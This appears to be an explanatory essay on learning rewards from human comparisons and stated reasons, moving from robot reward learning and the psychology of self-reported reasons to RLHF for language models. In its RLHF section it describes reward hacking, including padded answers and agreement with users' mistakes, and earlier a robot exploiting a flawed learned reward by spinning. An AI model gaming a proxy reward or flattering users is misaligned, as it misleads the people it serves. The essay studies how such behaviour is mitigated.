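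More choices between the large red box and the small blue box won't show whether she cares about size or colour. Suppose a box scores 1 on size if it is large and 0 if it is small, and 1 on colour if it is red and 0 if it is blue. The large red box is one unit ahead on both scores, so her choices depend only on the sum of the weights she gives to size and colour. A weight of 2 on size and 0 on colour therefore predicts the same choices as 0 on size and 2 on colour, however noisy her choices are. She could resolve the ambiguity by saying she chose the red box "because it's larger".

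### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Causal confusion means crediting a choice to a feature that only happened to accompany its real cause. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known reward, then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

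| Task | Model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Speed and reward had been slightly correlated in the training data, and the spinning robot moved faster than in any training example. The learned reward was far higher for spinning than for successful reaching, so the fault was in the reward and not in the robot's later training.

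Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, because there the model had used a relevant input incorrectly. In most training examples the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model rewarded moving it as far as possible in that direction, even behind the patient's head. A person who said she liked that the spoon got closer to the mouth would have named the right feature but not corrected this mistake.

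An explanation is also useless if it refers to something the model can't observe. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding model, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The paper still recommends using people's knowledge where they can tell a learner which of its inputs matter.

### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had already tried this by following each comparison with a second question, about which feature was most responsible for the preference. They treat the answer as another noisy choice, this time from a list of features:

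P(she names feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × size of the difference in f)

She is therefore likely to name a feature if she cares about it and the two options differ a lot in it. In the box example with β at 1, she names size 88% of the time if her weights are 2 on size and 0 on colour, and 12% of the time if the weights are reversed. A robot that starts with even odds on these two cases becomes 88% sure that she cares about size after she names it once, whereas the comparison alone would have left it at 50%. A comparison provides at most 1 bit of information, and an answer chosen from a list of seven features can add up to 2.8 bits more.

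Basu and colleagues tested the idea on driving styles, with seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. The system learned the right reward faster from simulated users who answered both questions than from those who only compared. Ten students then answered 20 comparisons with the extra question and 20 without, and the system learned one reward from each set. In ten new traffic scenes, the students preferred the car trained with the extra question 74% of the time. However, that car was trained on up to 40 answers and the other on 20, so the study doesn't show that asking for a reason is better than asking for another comparison.

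A pilot study suggested that people also compare more reliably when they have to name a feature. The fitted β was 5.65 with the extra question and 1.6 without it. When two options differ by one unit of reward, these values correspond to choosing the better one 99.6% and 83% of the time. Users said the extra question helped them compare. But the system had also picked different pairs for them, which differed in only a few features and were probably easier to judge, so some of the benefit may have come from the choice of pairs.

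People don't always know which feature mattered, and letting them answer "I don't know" helped in simulation. But the system learned much less when it also tried to predict these answers and choose its questions accordingly. Basu and colleagues had expected a better model of the user to improve the results, and suspect that the model interacted badly with their rule for choosing questions.

### What people leave out

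If someone explains her choice by size and doesn't mention colour, colour probably didn't matter to her. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to create new training data. A person reports which option she prefers, which she prefers on each feature, and what mattered to her overall. The system then swaps the values of the features she didn't mention and keeps her preference the same. If she chose a large red box over a small blue one and mentioned only size, the system swaps the colours and adds the missing comparison, in which a large blue box beats a small red one. If she mentions one of six features, her answer can produce up to 31 extra comparisons.

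In simulated tests on choosing mushrooms, this method needed fewer answers than comparisons alone. It helped most when only one of the six features mattered, since the system could then swap the other five. It also did better on the flight-booking data that Lin and colleagues had collected, where GPT-4 inferred which features people cared about from their descriptions.

But people may leave out things that do matter. Suppose Alice picks a flight that is nonstop, $20 cheaper, and leaves at a better time than the alternative. Avoiding the stop is worth $30 to her and the better time is worth $20. She says she chose it because it is nonstop, which is its biggest advantage. If the system swaps the two flights' prices and times, the nonstop flight becomes $10 worse for her overall, yet the system still records that she prefers it. Swapping only values that appear in the pair, as Peng and colleagues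 do, is more cautious than assuming that price never matters to her, but it doesn't prevent this error.

They also measured the burden on people. Three groups of 12 online participants answered 30 questions each. The group that compared individual features as well as whole mushrooms took longer than the group that only compared mushrooms, and found it harder and more frustrating. The group that also described what mattered showed no significant increase on any of these measures. Adding a description seems unlikely to make the job easier, so chance differences between such small groups may explain the result. Participants also worked from scoring rules the researchers gave them, so they knew exactly why one mushroom was better.

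In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) let people explain their preferences in their own words. Forty online participants chose between pairs of videos in which a simulated robot moved among three people to reach a star, and half of the participants could add a written reason to each choice. GPT-4 matched each reason to up to three features (speed, distance to people and distance to the goal) and judged whether the person was praising or criticising the robot. The system then found the part of the preferred video where each matched feature was highest or lowest, and raised or lowered the reward there. The robot trained with reasons scored about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for one trained on the same number of comparisons without reasons.

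Participants gave written reasons for only 61% of their preferences, and GPT-4 sometimes misread those reasons. It agreed with a human reader about the features in 86% of cases, and about 12% of the time it picked out a feature the person hadn't mentioned.

Language can play the same role for demonstrations. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses an instruction and a demonstration to identify which parts of the robot's input are irrelevant. Training then penalises the reward model for responding to those parts.

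### Turning a reason into a direction

Most of these methods need someone to list the features in advance. ReCouPLe, the method that Hwang and colleagues propose, works directly with a sentence such as "the cube is larger". It has five steps:

1. A language model turns the task description and the reason into two vectors, which are lists of numbers. Training doesn't change this model.
2. A second network, the encoder, turns each trajectory into a vector of the same length. This is the only part that learns.
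3. The reward of a trajectory is the dot product of its vector with the task's vector. To calculate it, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.
4. The reason's vector serves as an axis. The method splits the trajectory's vector into a part that lies along this axis and a part at right angles to it.
5. Each part has its own dot product with the task's vector, and the two add up to the full reward.

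The split in step 4 uses the standard formula for a projection:

part along = (trajectory · reason) / (reason · reason) × reason

part across = trajectory − part along

This example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones are much longer. Let the reason be (2, 1) and the task (0, 1), so the reward is the second number of the trajectory's vector. Suppose the encoder currently represents picking up the large red box as (3, 4). Its dot product with the reason is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and the reason's dot product with itself is 5. The part along the axis is therefore 10/5 = 2 times the reason, or (4, 2), and the part across is (3, 4) − (4, 2) = (−1, 2).

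| Box picked up | Trajectory | Part along | Part across | Reward along | Reward across | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (3, 4) | (4, 2) | (−1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Small blue | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large blue | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Small red | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In this example, size lies along the axis and colour is perpendicular to it. The full reward ranks the large red box well above the small blue one, so ordinary training on comparisons has little to correct. But the full reward also ranks the small red box above the large blue one, by 3 to 2.

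ReCouPLe trains the encoder with three penalties, known as loss terms. The first applies the noisy-choice formula only to the reward along the axis. The large red box leads by only one unit there, which gives its choice a probability of 73%, so training widens the gap. The strict version of the second term penalises the square of any difference in reward across the axis, here (2 − 0)² = 4. Once training has removed that difference, colour no longer affects the reward and the large blue box wins. A looser version only encourages the gap along the axis to be larger than the gap across it, and adds the ordinary loss for comparisons. The third term applies when the reward along the axis makes up more than a set share of the total, which keeps the model from reducing the whole reward to the stated reason.

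None of this guarantees that size will lie along the axis, because the encoder has to learn what the axis stands for. If every large box in training is red, the encoder could place redness there and satisfy all three terms. The experiments avoid this by training on several tasks at once. The larger cube is red in some tasks and blue in others, while the reason is always that the cube is larger, so only size can explain the preferences in every task along a single axis. The reason helps by indicating that different tasks depend on the same feature. ReCouPLe's losses alone could therefore not solve the original red-box problem, in which all the data come from one task.

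### What happened when the colours changed

Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to pick up, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. After training, they swapped the colours and checked how often each reward model still scored the right trajectory higher. The table gives results for the strict version of ReCouPLe and for a simpler way of using reasons, adapted from Peng and colleagues. The simpler method trains the reward model to score the preferred trajectory higher along the reason's axis but leaves the rest of the reward unrestricted.

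| Input and number of training tasks | Test task | Comparisons from that task only | Comparisons from all the tasks | Simpler use of reasons | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements, 2 | Pick | 54.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Measurements, 4 | Pick | 54.0% | 70.7% | 70.0% | 77.3% |
| Measurements, 4 | Pull | 86.7% | 90.7% | 91.3% | 86.0% |
| Images, 2 | Pick | 16.7% | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% |
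| Images, 4 | Pick | 16.7% | 53.3% | 80.7% | 96.0% |
| Images, 4 | Pull | 5.3% | 58.7% | 83.3% | 98.0% |

In the first row, ReCouPLe's 82.0% is 22 points higher than the result for a model trained on comparisons from the same two tasks without reasons. It is 28 points higher than the 54.0% in that row, but that model was trained on only one task. With four tasks, the gain from reasons falls to less than 7 points, because comparisons from more varied tasks already help to separate size from colour. On "Pull", ReCouPLe did worse than comparisons without reasons.

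The gains were much larger when the models worked from images. Guessing would score 50%, so a model that scored 16.7% was systematically choosing by colour, or by something else that changed with it. ReCouPLe corrected most of these errors. It also did better when the misleading feature was the background colour. In one such test, the looser version scored 79.3%, compared with 23.3% for plain comparisons.

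Reasons also helped with a task the models had never seen. Hwang and colleagues trained models on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall, then tested them on lifting it with no wall. The strict version of ReCouPLe scored 66.3%, while training on comparisons alone scored 54.7%. A score of 66.3% is still far from reliable, and the test used only 100 pairs. Both versions of ReCouPLe did somewhat worse than comparisons alone on one of the training tasks, pushing the puck past a wall.

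People would not have to explain every choice. Accuracy on "Pick" was 78.3% when a quarter of the pairs came with reasons, close to the 82.0% when all of them did. Using sixteen paraphrases of the reason, including "smaller cube is not picked", worked slightly better than repeating one sentence.

However, none of these reasons came from people explaining their own choices. In the cube tasks, the same true sentence accompanied every preference. In the puck tasks, the researchers calculated how much each part of the known reward favoured the preferred trajectory, then sampled a reason that usually named one of the larger contributions. The reasons were therefore accurate by design, or nearly so. People's explanations may be less accurate, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations could be noisy or costly to collect. All the tests also took place in simulation.

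### Learning to predict the reason

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) did use human labels in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. People compared 350 pairs of routes for a simulated off-road robot and ticked one or more reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

Their reward model has a shared layer and two outputs, called heads. The reward head scores each moment of a route, and training adjusts the scores so that the preferred route gets the higher total. The reason head predicts which reasons the person ticked for that route. Training adjusts the shared layer to reduce both heads' errors, so learning to predict "safe clearance" should make this layer more likely to represent distance from obstacles, which the reward head can then use. The link between reasons and rewards is looser than in ReCouPLe,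 because the reward head need not use what the reason head has learned. In the red-box example, the reason head could also learn to predict "larger" from the colour red.

The robot then learned to maximise the ordinary task reward plus a fraction of the learned human reward. It reached the goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained only on the task reward. But this comparison shows the effect of adding human feedback of any kind. To isolate the effect of the reasons, Nayak and colleagues added them separately from regularisation, a penalty on rewards that are very large or change abruptly over time. Three annotators also judged the resulting routes without knowing which robot had produced them.

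| Weight on human reward | Reward model trained on | Success | Chosen by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Comparisons | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | Comparisons, with regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | Comparisons and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Comparisons | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | Comparisons and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
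| 0.2 | Comparisons, with regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | Comparisons and reasons, with regularisation | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons clearly helped when there was no regularisation, especially in the annotators' judgements. But regularisation alone did at least as well, and it requires no extra effort from people. With regularisation, adding reasons raised success slightly at one weight and lowered it at the other, and barely changed the annotators' judgements, though it increased the robot's distance from obstacles in both cases. For someone who can regularise the reward anyway, these results are weak evidence for collecting reasons.

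### Choosing better comparisons instead

The robot can solve the original red-box problem without an explanation. If it shows the person two red boxes that differ only in size, her choice must be about size.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method built around such comparisons. The robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people often attend to some features and neglect others. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget about its distance from her. The robot estimates which features she neglected, discards what it had inferred about them, and looks for the most informative comparisons, which are usually pairs that differ in those features. It can also tell her which features to focus on, so that the subject of her answer is clear in advance.

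In a study with 12 people, the choice of comparisons and the instruction each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. The instruction also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. However, the robot received the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to estimate.

The instruction has a drawback that applies to reasons too. If people attend to only one feature, the robot can't learn from their answers how to trade it off against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. One participant was unsure "how much to prioritize" the feature they had been told to look at. Similarly, a robot can't learn from "because it's larger" how far it should go to fetch a larger box.

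Sometimes the useful comparison is impossible in the robot's current surroundings, for example because every large box there is red. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by changing the simulated scene. It samples several candidate rewards that fit the person's answers so far and works out what the robot would do under each. It then searches for the scene in which comparing these behaviours would reveal the most about which reward is right. If one candidate gives more reward for large boxes and another for red ones, a large blue box beside a small red one would help tell them apart. In tests, people reported a lower mental workload than with earlier methods.

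Both approaches need control over what people compare. A developer with a fixed collection of old comparisons lacks that control, as does a robot that can't simulate the relevant scenes. Scenes can also vary only in ways that someone has made adjustable, whereas a person explaining a choice may mention a feature that nobody thought to vary.

### The price of a reason

Whether reasons are worth collecting depends on how many extra comparisons people could make in the same time. Hwang and colleagues varied the number of comparisons per task in the two-task version of their cube experiment, so their figures allow a rough estimate.

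| Comparisons per task | "Pick", without reasons | "Pick", with reasons | "Place", without reasons | "Place", with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 74.7% |
| 500 | 62.7% | 82.0% | 76.0% | 84.7% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| 2,000 | 69.3% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 92.0% |

On "Pick", 200 comparisons with reasons beat 2,000 without, so collecting the reasons would have been worthwhile even if each had taken as long as nine comparisons. On "Place", 500 comparisons without reasons did slightly better than 200 with them, so each reason was worth less than one and a half extra comparisons. These results are averages over three training runs, and the fall from 82.0% to 76.7% as the data doubled suggests they are noisy.

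A reason is also more useful when the features are more closely correlated in the data. If size and colour always match, no number of further comparisons can show which one matters. If they match only most of the time, the exceptions will eventually show which one matters, so a reason just saves time.

It is much less certain that reasons are worth the extra effort of giving them. Students in the study by Basu and colleagues were willing to answer the additional questions about features, but online participants in the study by Holk and colleagues left the explanation box blank for more than a third of their preferences. None of the studies that collected reasons from people gave two groups equal time, had one group compare and explain while the other only compared, and then checked which group's robot behaved better.

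## Are the reasons people give the ones that moved them?

In most of the robot experiments, researchers assumed that people give accurate reasons, and Hwang and colleagues supplied true ones themselves. People's own explanations can be much less dependable. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a survey in which 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had affected them.

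People also credit things that made no difference. In another of their studies, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. For some students, the researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut had no detectable effect on how moving students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact.

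Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their decisions by judging which causes would be plausible, as an outsider would, rather than by looking back at how they decided. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application and judge the applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers said how much each detail had affected their judgements, and outsiders who had not seen the application guessed how much it would.

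| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows what counts as a sign of it, but the outsiders were just as accurate.

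This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each correlation uses only five details and compares averages across groups, so the study can't show whether a reader knew how her own judgement differed from other people's. Critics who reanalysed the data objected to the statistics and found clear evidence that readers did have some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

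### Explaining a choice one never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives a false reason. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the 354 switches at once, and no more than 26% by any measure.

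Raters who didn't know which faces had been switched found the explanations for switched faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some of these explanations mentioned features that the chosen face lacked, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman. Others fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face on the card was solemn. The researchers call the failure to notice a switch "choice blindness", and it also occurs with tastes and smells. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas in a shop, and people detected no more than a third of the switches.

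People sometimes argue for the opposite of a moral view they have just stated, even though moral views should be harder to reverse than a preference between strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of e-mail appeared to have supported it. When people read out and explained their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People corrected reversals more often when their original ratings were strong, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had rated a statement 1 or 9.

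The main objection is that people may notice a switch and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 64 people at a computer, later asking them which pairs of pictures had been switched. With colour photographs, people objected to 56% of the switches and afterwards identified 115 of the 138 they had not objected to. Many had thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the switch was part of the experiment. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) also found that people report more switches when the experimenter seems less reliable.

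*Restoring sight* estimates that people had noticed 65.5% of the switches they didn't report, but that figure depends heavily on the colour photographs. With faces, which the original experiment also used, people later picked out only 20 of the 68 switches they hadn't reported. Their memory for faces was poor, since they also picked out only 53% of the switches they had objected to aloud. A rough correction for this and for wrong guesses suggests that they had noticed about half of the unreported switches. Their pupils also widened at switches they never reported, as pupils do when people are surprised.

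These results are much stronger evidence that people know what they chose than that the reasons they give are true. Ten people in the colour-photograph experiment never objected to a switch, and eight of them said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. A machine that recorded those reasons would learn something false, whether or not the speakers knew they were inventing them. Some of the others had changed their minds between two similar pictures, so their new reasons could be sincere.

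People are also harder to fool about things they know or care about. *Restoring sight* cites a study in which children noticed about 85% of switches between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which adults noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking people for their reasons can change the preference those reasons are meant to explain. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams that experts had also rated. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who just tasted the jams. In a teaching version of the experiment by JoVE, a publisher of science videos, the average correlation with the experts' ratings was near 0.6 for participants who gave no reasons and below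 0.2 for those who did.

A second experiment, with 243 students choosing courses, showed a similar effect. Evaluating every attribute of every course also moved students' choices away from expert opinion. Peng and colleagues used a worryingly similar method, asking people which option they preferred on each feature.

People can reasonably disagree with experts about what they like, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used people's own later satisfaction as the standard in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia two art posters (a Monet and a Van Gogh) and three humorous ones. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each then privately chose a poster to take home. Of those who hadn't given reasons, 95% chose an art poster, compared with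 64% of those who had. In phone calls an average of 25 days later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others were.

Wilson and colleagues think the students settled on whatever was easiest to put into words. The students wrote about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, though hardly anyone who wasn't asked for reasons chose those posters. The attitude implied by a student's reasons closely matched her ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93. On this account, her usual taste returned once the poster was on her wall and she had stopped analysing it.

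The results only partly fit this account. Among students who chose an art poster, those who had given reasons were also less satisfied later, even though their choice hadn't changed. The groups are too small to tell whether that difference is real. The effect on later satisfaction appeared mainly among students who had taken few art courses. Wilson and colleagues expect giving reasons to do little harm when the plausible reasons are few and probably correct, as when choosing a can opener.

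In most of the robot experiments, researchers asked people for a reason after each choice, so the question could not affect that choice but could affect the next one. Basu and colleagues found that people compared driving styles more consistently when they also had to name a feature. These people may have been judging more carefully, or they may have started to judge by whatever they could name. Either change would raise the fitted β.

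### When people do know

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon viewed self-reports more favourably than Nisbett and Wilson did, and Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the disagreement as typical of the wider debate. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they do a task, but if asked later why they did it, they may have to work out an answer from information they never attended to. Later tests supported the warning about delay, as people who reconstructed their thoughts afterwards forgot or made up a good deal.

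The two positions are closer than they seem. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people might be accurate if interrupted in the middle of a decision, but they mainly deny that people can accurately answer a "why" question afterward, even seconds later.

Wilson and colleagues add that paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt preferences the way analysing reasons does. Together these findings suggest asking Alice what she is looking at while she chooses, and inferring her reasons instead of asking for them. Her answer could still leave out influences such as an option's position, which can affect people without their attending to it.

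Other psychologists think the case against self-knowledge is overstated. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that many famous experiments tested people's awareness poorly. According to Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, their later book argues that much of the evidence for unconscious influences fails to replicate. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* considers the kind of choice that reward learning usually models, which depends on several attributes, such as a holiday home's location, size and decor. It points out that people are often more confident in their better choices, which suggests that they have some awareness of how they chose.

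### Predicting people and learning what they stand by

To predict what Alice will do, Rob needs the reasons that actually moved her, whether or not she endorses them. He might instead want to act for her in ways she would defend, and for that he needs to learn what she stands by.

Rob can predict which stockings Alice will choose better from where each pair lies than from what she says about the weave. But if he is buying stockings for her, he should ignore position, because she would presumably reject it as a reason if she knew it had influenced her. Her remark about the weave may be wrong about what caused her choice and still correctly describe what she wants from stockings. The stocking study is therefore a reason to doubt that stated reasons predict choices well, but it gives little reason to doubt that they show what people want.

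The moral survey is a bigger problem for the second use, because people defended views they had rejected a few minutes earlier. Hall and colleagues suggest this may partly reflect a healthy openness on hard questions. Even so, Rob couldn't tell from one sincere argument which view Alice would defend next week. He would do better to ask her on several occasions and give more weight to answers that stay the same.

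The poster study is a problem for both uses. A student's reasons predicted her ratings that day, but according to the authors they would poorly predict her taste a few weeks later. If standing by a choice includes being content to live with it, the reasons were misleading there too. However, later contentment isn't always the right standard. Wilson and colleagues note that examining one's reasons could help when the feeling behind them is a prejudice. A manager who dislikes an applicant and can find no reason she would defend should probably distrust the dislike.

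The two uses also call for different checks. Rob can test whether weave moved Alice by rearranging the stockings and seeing whether her choice follows the weave or the position. He can then tell her the result and ask whether he should go by weave or position when he shops for her, which checks whether she endorses weave as a reason.

### What a fallible reason is worth

For either purpose, Rob can treat a stated reason as another noisy observation. Suppose Alice's choice fits two explanations equally well, and she has the same chance of naming the wrong one whichever is true. The information gain from her answer is then 1 bit minus the entropy of her error rate, as with a comparison between two options.

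| Probability that the reason is right | Information gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.71 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit |

A reason that is right four times out of five is therefore useful, since repeating the same choice would add no information. But its value falls quickly as errors become more common. None of the experiments above shows how often people correctly explain their ordinary choices. The card tricks, for example, measured how often people noticed a switch.

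The table also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, but Nisbett and Wilson found them "regular and systematic". Suppose Alice always buys coffee from a shop that pays its growers well and is also the nearest to her home. Rob thinks she is equally likely to go there for the growers or for convenience. She always says it is for the growers, because that sounds better. If Rob assumes that each answer is independent and right with probability 0.8, he becomes 80% sure after one answer and 99.9% sure after five. Yet she would have given the same answers if she went only for convenience, so he has learned nothing about why she goes there.

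If a nearer shop opens that pays growers badly, Rob may then wrongly predict that she will keep shopping at the old one. Her answer could still be a good guide to what he should buy for her, if she sincerely believes in paying growers fairly and doesn't just like to be heard saying so.

A bias of this kind does much less harm if Rob knows about it. Suppose Alice always mentions the growers when they are her real reason, and admits to convenience half the time when it is. Her answers are right 75% of the time. When she mentions the growers, Rob should be only 67% sure that they are her real reason, but when she admits to convenience he can be certain. On average, her answer gives him 0.31 bits of information about her reason, compared with 0.19 bits from someone who is also right 75% of the time but errs equally in both directions. To interpret her answers this way, Rob has to know how often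 she admits to the less flattering motive, and he can't learn that from her explanations alone.

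## How do these ideas apply to language models?

A company that builds a chatbot can't write down a reward function for good answers, so it learns one from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the noisy-choice formula to fit a reward model to many human comparisons of answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model is a proxy reward, much like the function Alice wrote for Rob. The comparisons are also choices that people made for reasons nobody wrote down.

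### Chasing a high score

Every reward model makes errors, and training favours answers whose scores are too high. Suppose an answer's score is its real quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. If a model writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, on average half of its lead in score over a typical answer is error. Training also moves the model towards answers unlike any that people compared, for which the reward model's scores are as unreliable as Rob's were for lava.

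*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard demonstration of reward models diverging from human judgement to Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2023. These three used a stronger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, and found that its scores and the ordinary reward model's diverged as training went on. Common symptoms are padded answers and agreement with users' mistakes, which a reward model can't always distinguish from quality.

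Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift:

training objective = average reward − τ × drift from the starting model

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient τ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Its symbol in most papers is β, but it is a different quantity from the rationality coefficient.

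This penalty depends only on how far the model has moved, and not on how reliable the reward model is about its new answers. Hahami and colleagues therefore adjust the reward as well. They start from a range of possible rewards for each answer, with a probability for each, and reduce it to one number:

effective reward = −τ × ln(average of exp(−reward / τ))

Suppose an answer's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and τ is 1. The average of exp(0) and exp(−2) is 0.568, and the effective reward is the negative natural log of that, about 0.57, although the average reward is 1. An answer whose reward is certain to be 0.6 would therefore score higher.

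The formula comes from imagining an opponent who can make low rewards more likely but incurs a penalty for changing the probabilities. In the example, the opponent's best move is to raise the probability of a zero reward from 50% to 88%. This lowers the average reward to 0.24 and incurs a penalty of 0.33, for a total of 0.57.

| τ | Effective reward | Average − variance / (2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
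| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −4.00 |

The effective reward approaches the plain average as τ grows and the worst case as τ shrinks. The last column shows the result of subtracting a penalty for disagreement, a rule Rob could also have used in front of the lava. This result equals the effective reward when the uncertainty follows a bell curve. Otherwise it can be absurd, as in the last row, where an answer whose reward can't fall below 0 gets −4.

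Probability theory doesn't require a developer to be this cautious. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic version of the formula from Bayesian inference, and that version gives 1.43 for the same answer. They prefer the pessimistic version because they want to prevent reward hacking. For simplicity, they use τ to set both the penalty for drift and the degree of caution, though they acknowledge that the two don't have to match. They report no training experiments.

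The formula needs a plausible range of rewards, which often comes from an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models. With five models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. A worse problem is that the models may all share a fault. If the better answer in the training data was usually the longer one, every model may reward length, and their agreement will be mistaken for certainty.

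Reward models trained on comparisons also have no fixed zero. Comparisons show only how much better one answer is than another, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a given question doesn't change its preferences. Suppose one model scores answers A and B at 0 and 1, and a second scores them at 1 and 0. Each answer's worst score is 0, so they tie. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores makes B win, because the worst scores now both come from the first model. Developers have to agree on a common zero before they combine the scores.

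### Discounting fragile scores

The method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) needs only one reward model. It builds on a training procedure in which the language model writes several answers to the same question. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An error in a score does the most damage when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average, because training then reinforces an answer it should discourage.

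Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to change to move an answer across the average:

change needed = lead over the average score / distance from the average features

Suppose two answers both lead by 0.5, but the first lies at a distance of 5 from the group's average features and the second at a distance of 1. A change of 0.1 would cancel the first answer's lead, and a change of 0.5 would cancel the second's. The method multiplies each lead by 1 − (tolerance / change needed), so an answer farther from the average needs a larger lead to get the same multiplier. With a tolerance of 0.2, the multipliers are −1 for the first answer and 0.6 for the second. Training therefore discourages the first answer despite its high score and encourages the second less strongly than usual.

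Ono and colleagues tested this on small open Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's answer to one written by a person.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Standard training | Ensemble with variance penalty | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
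| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
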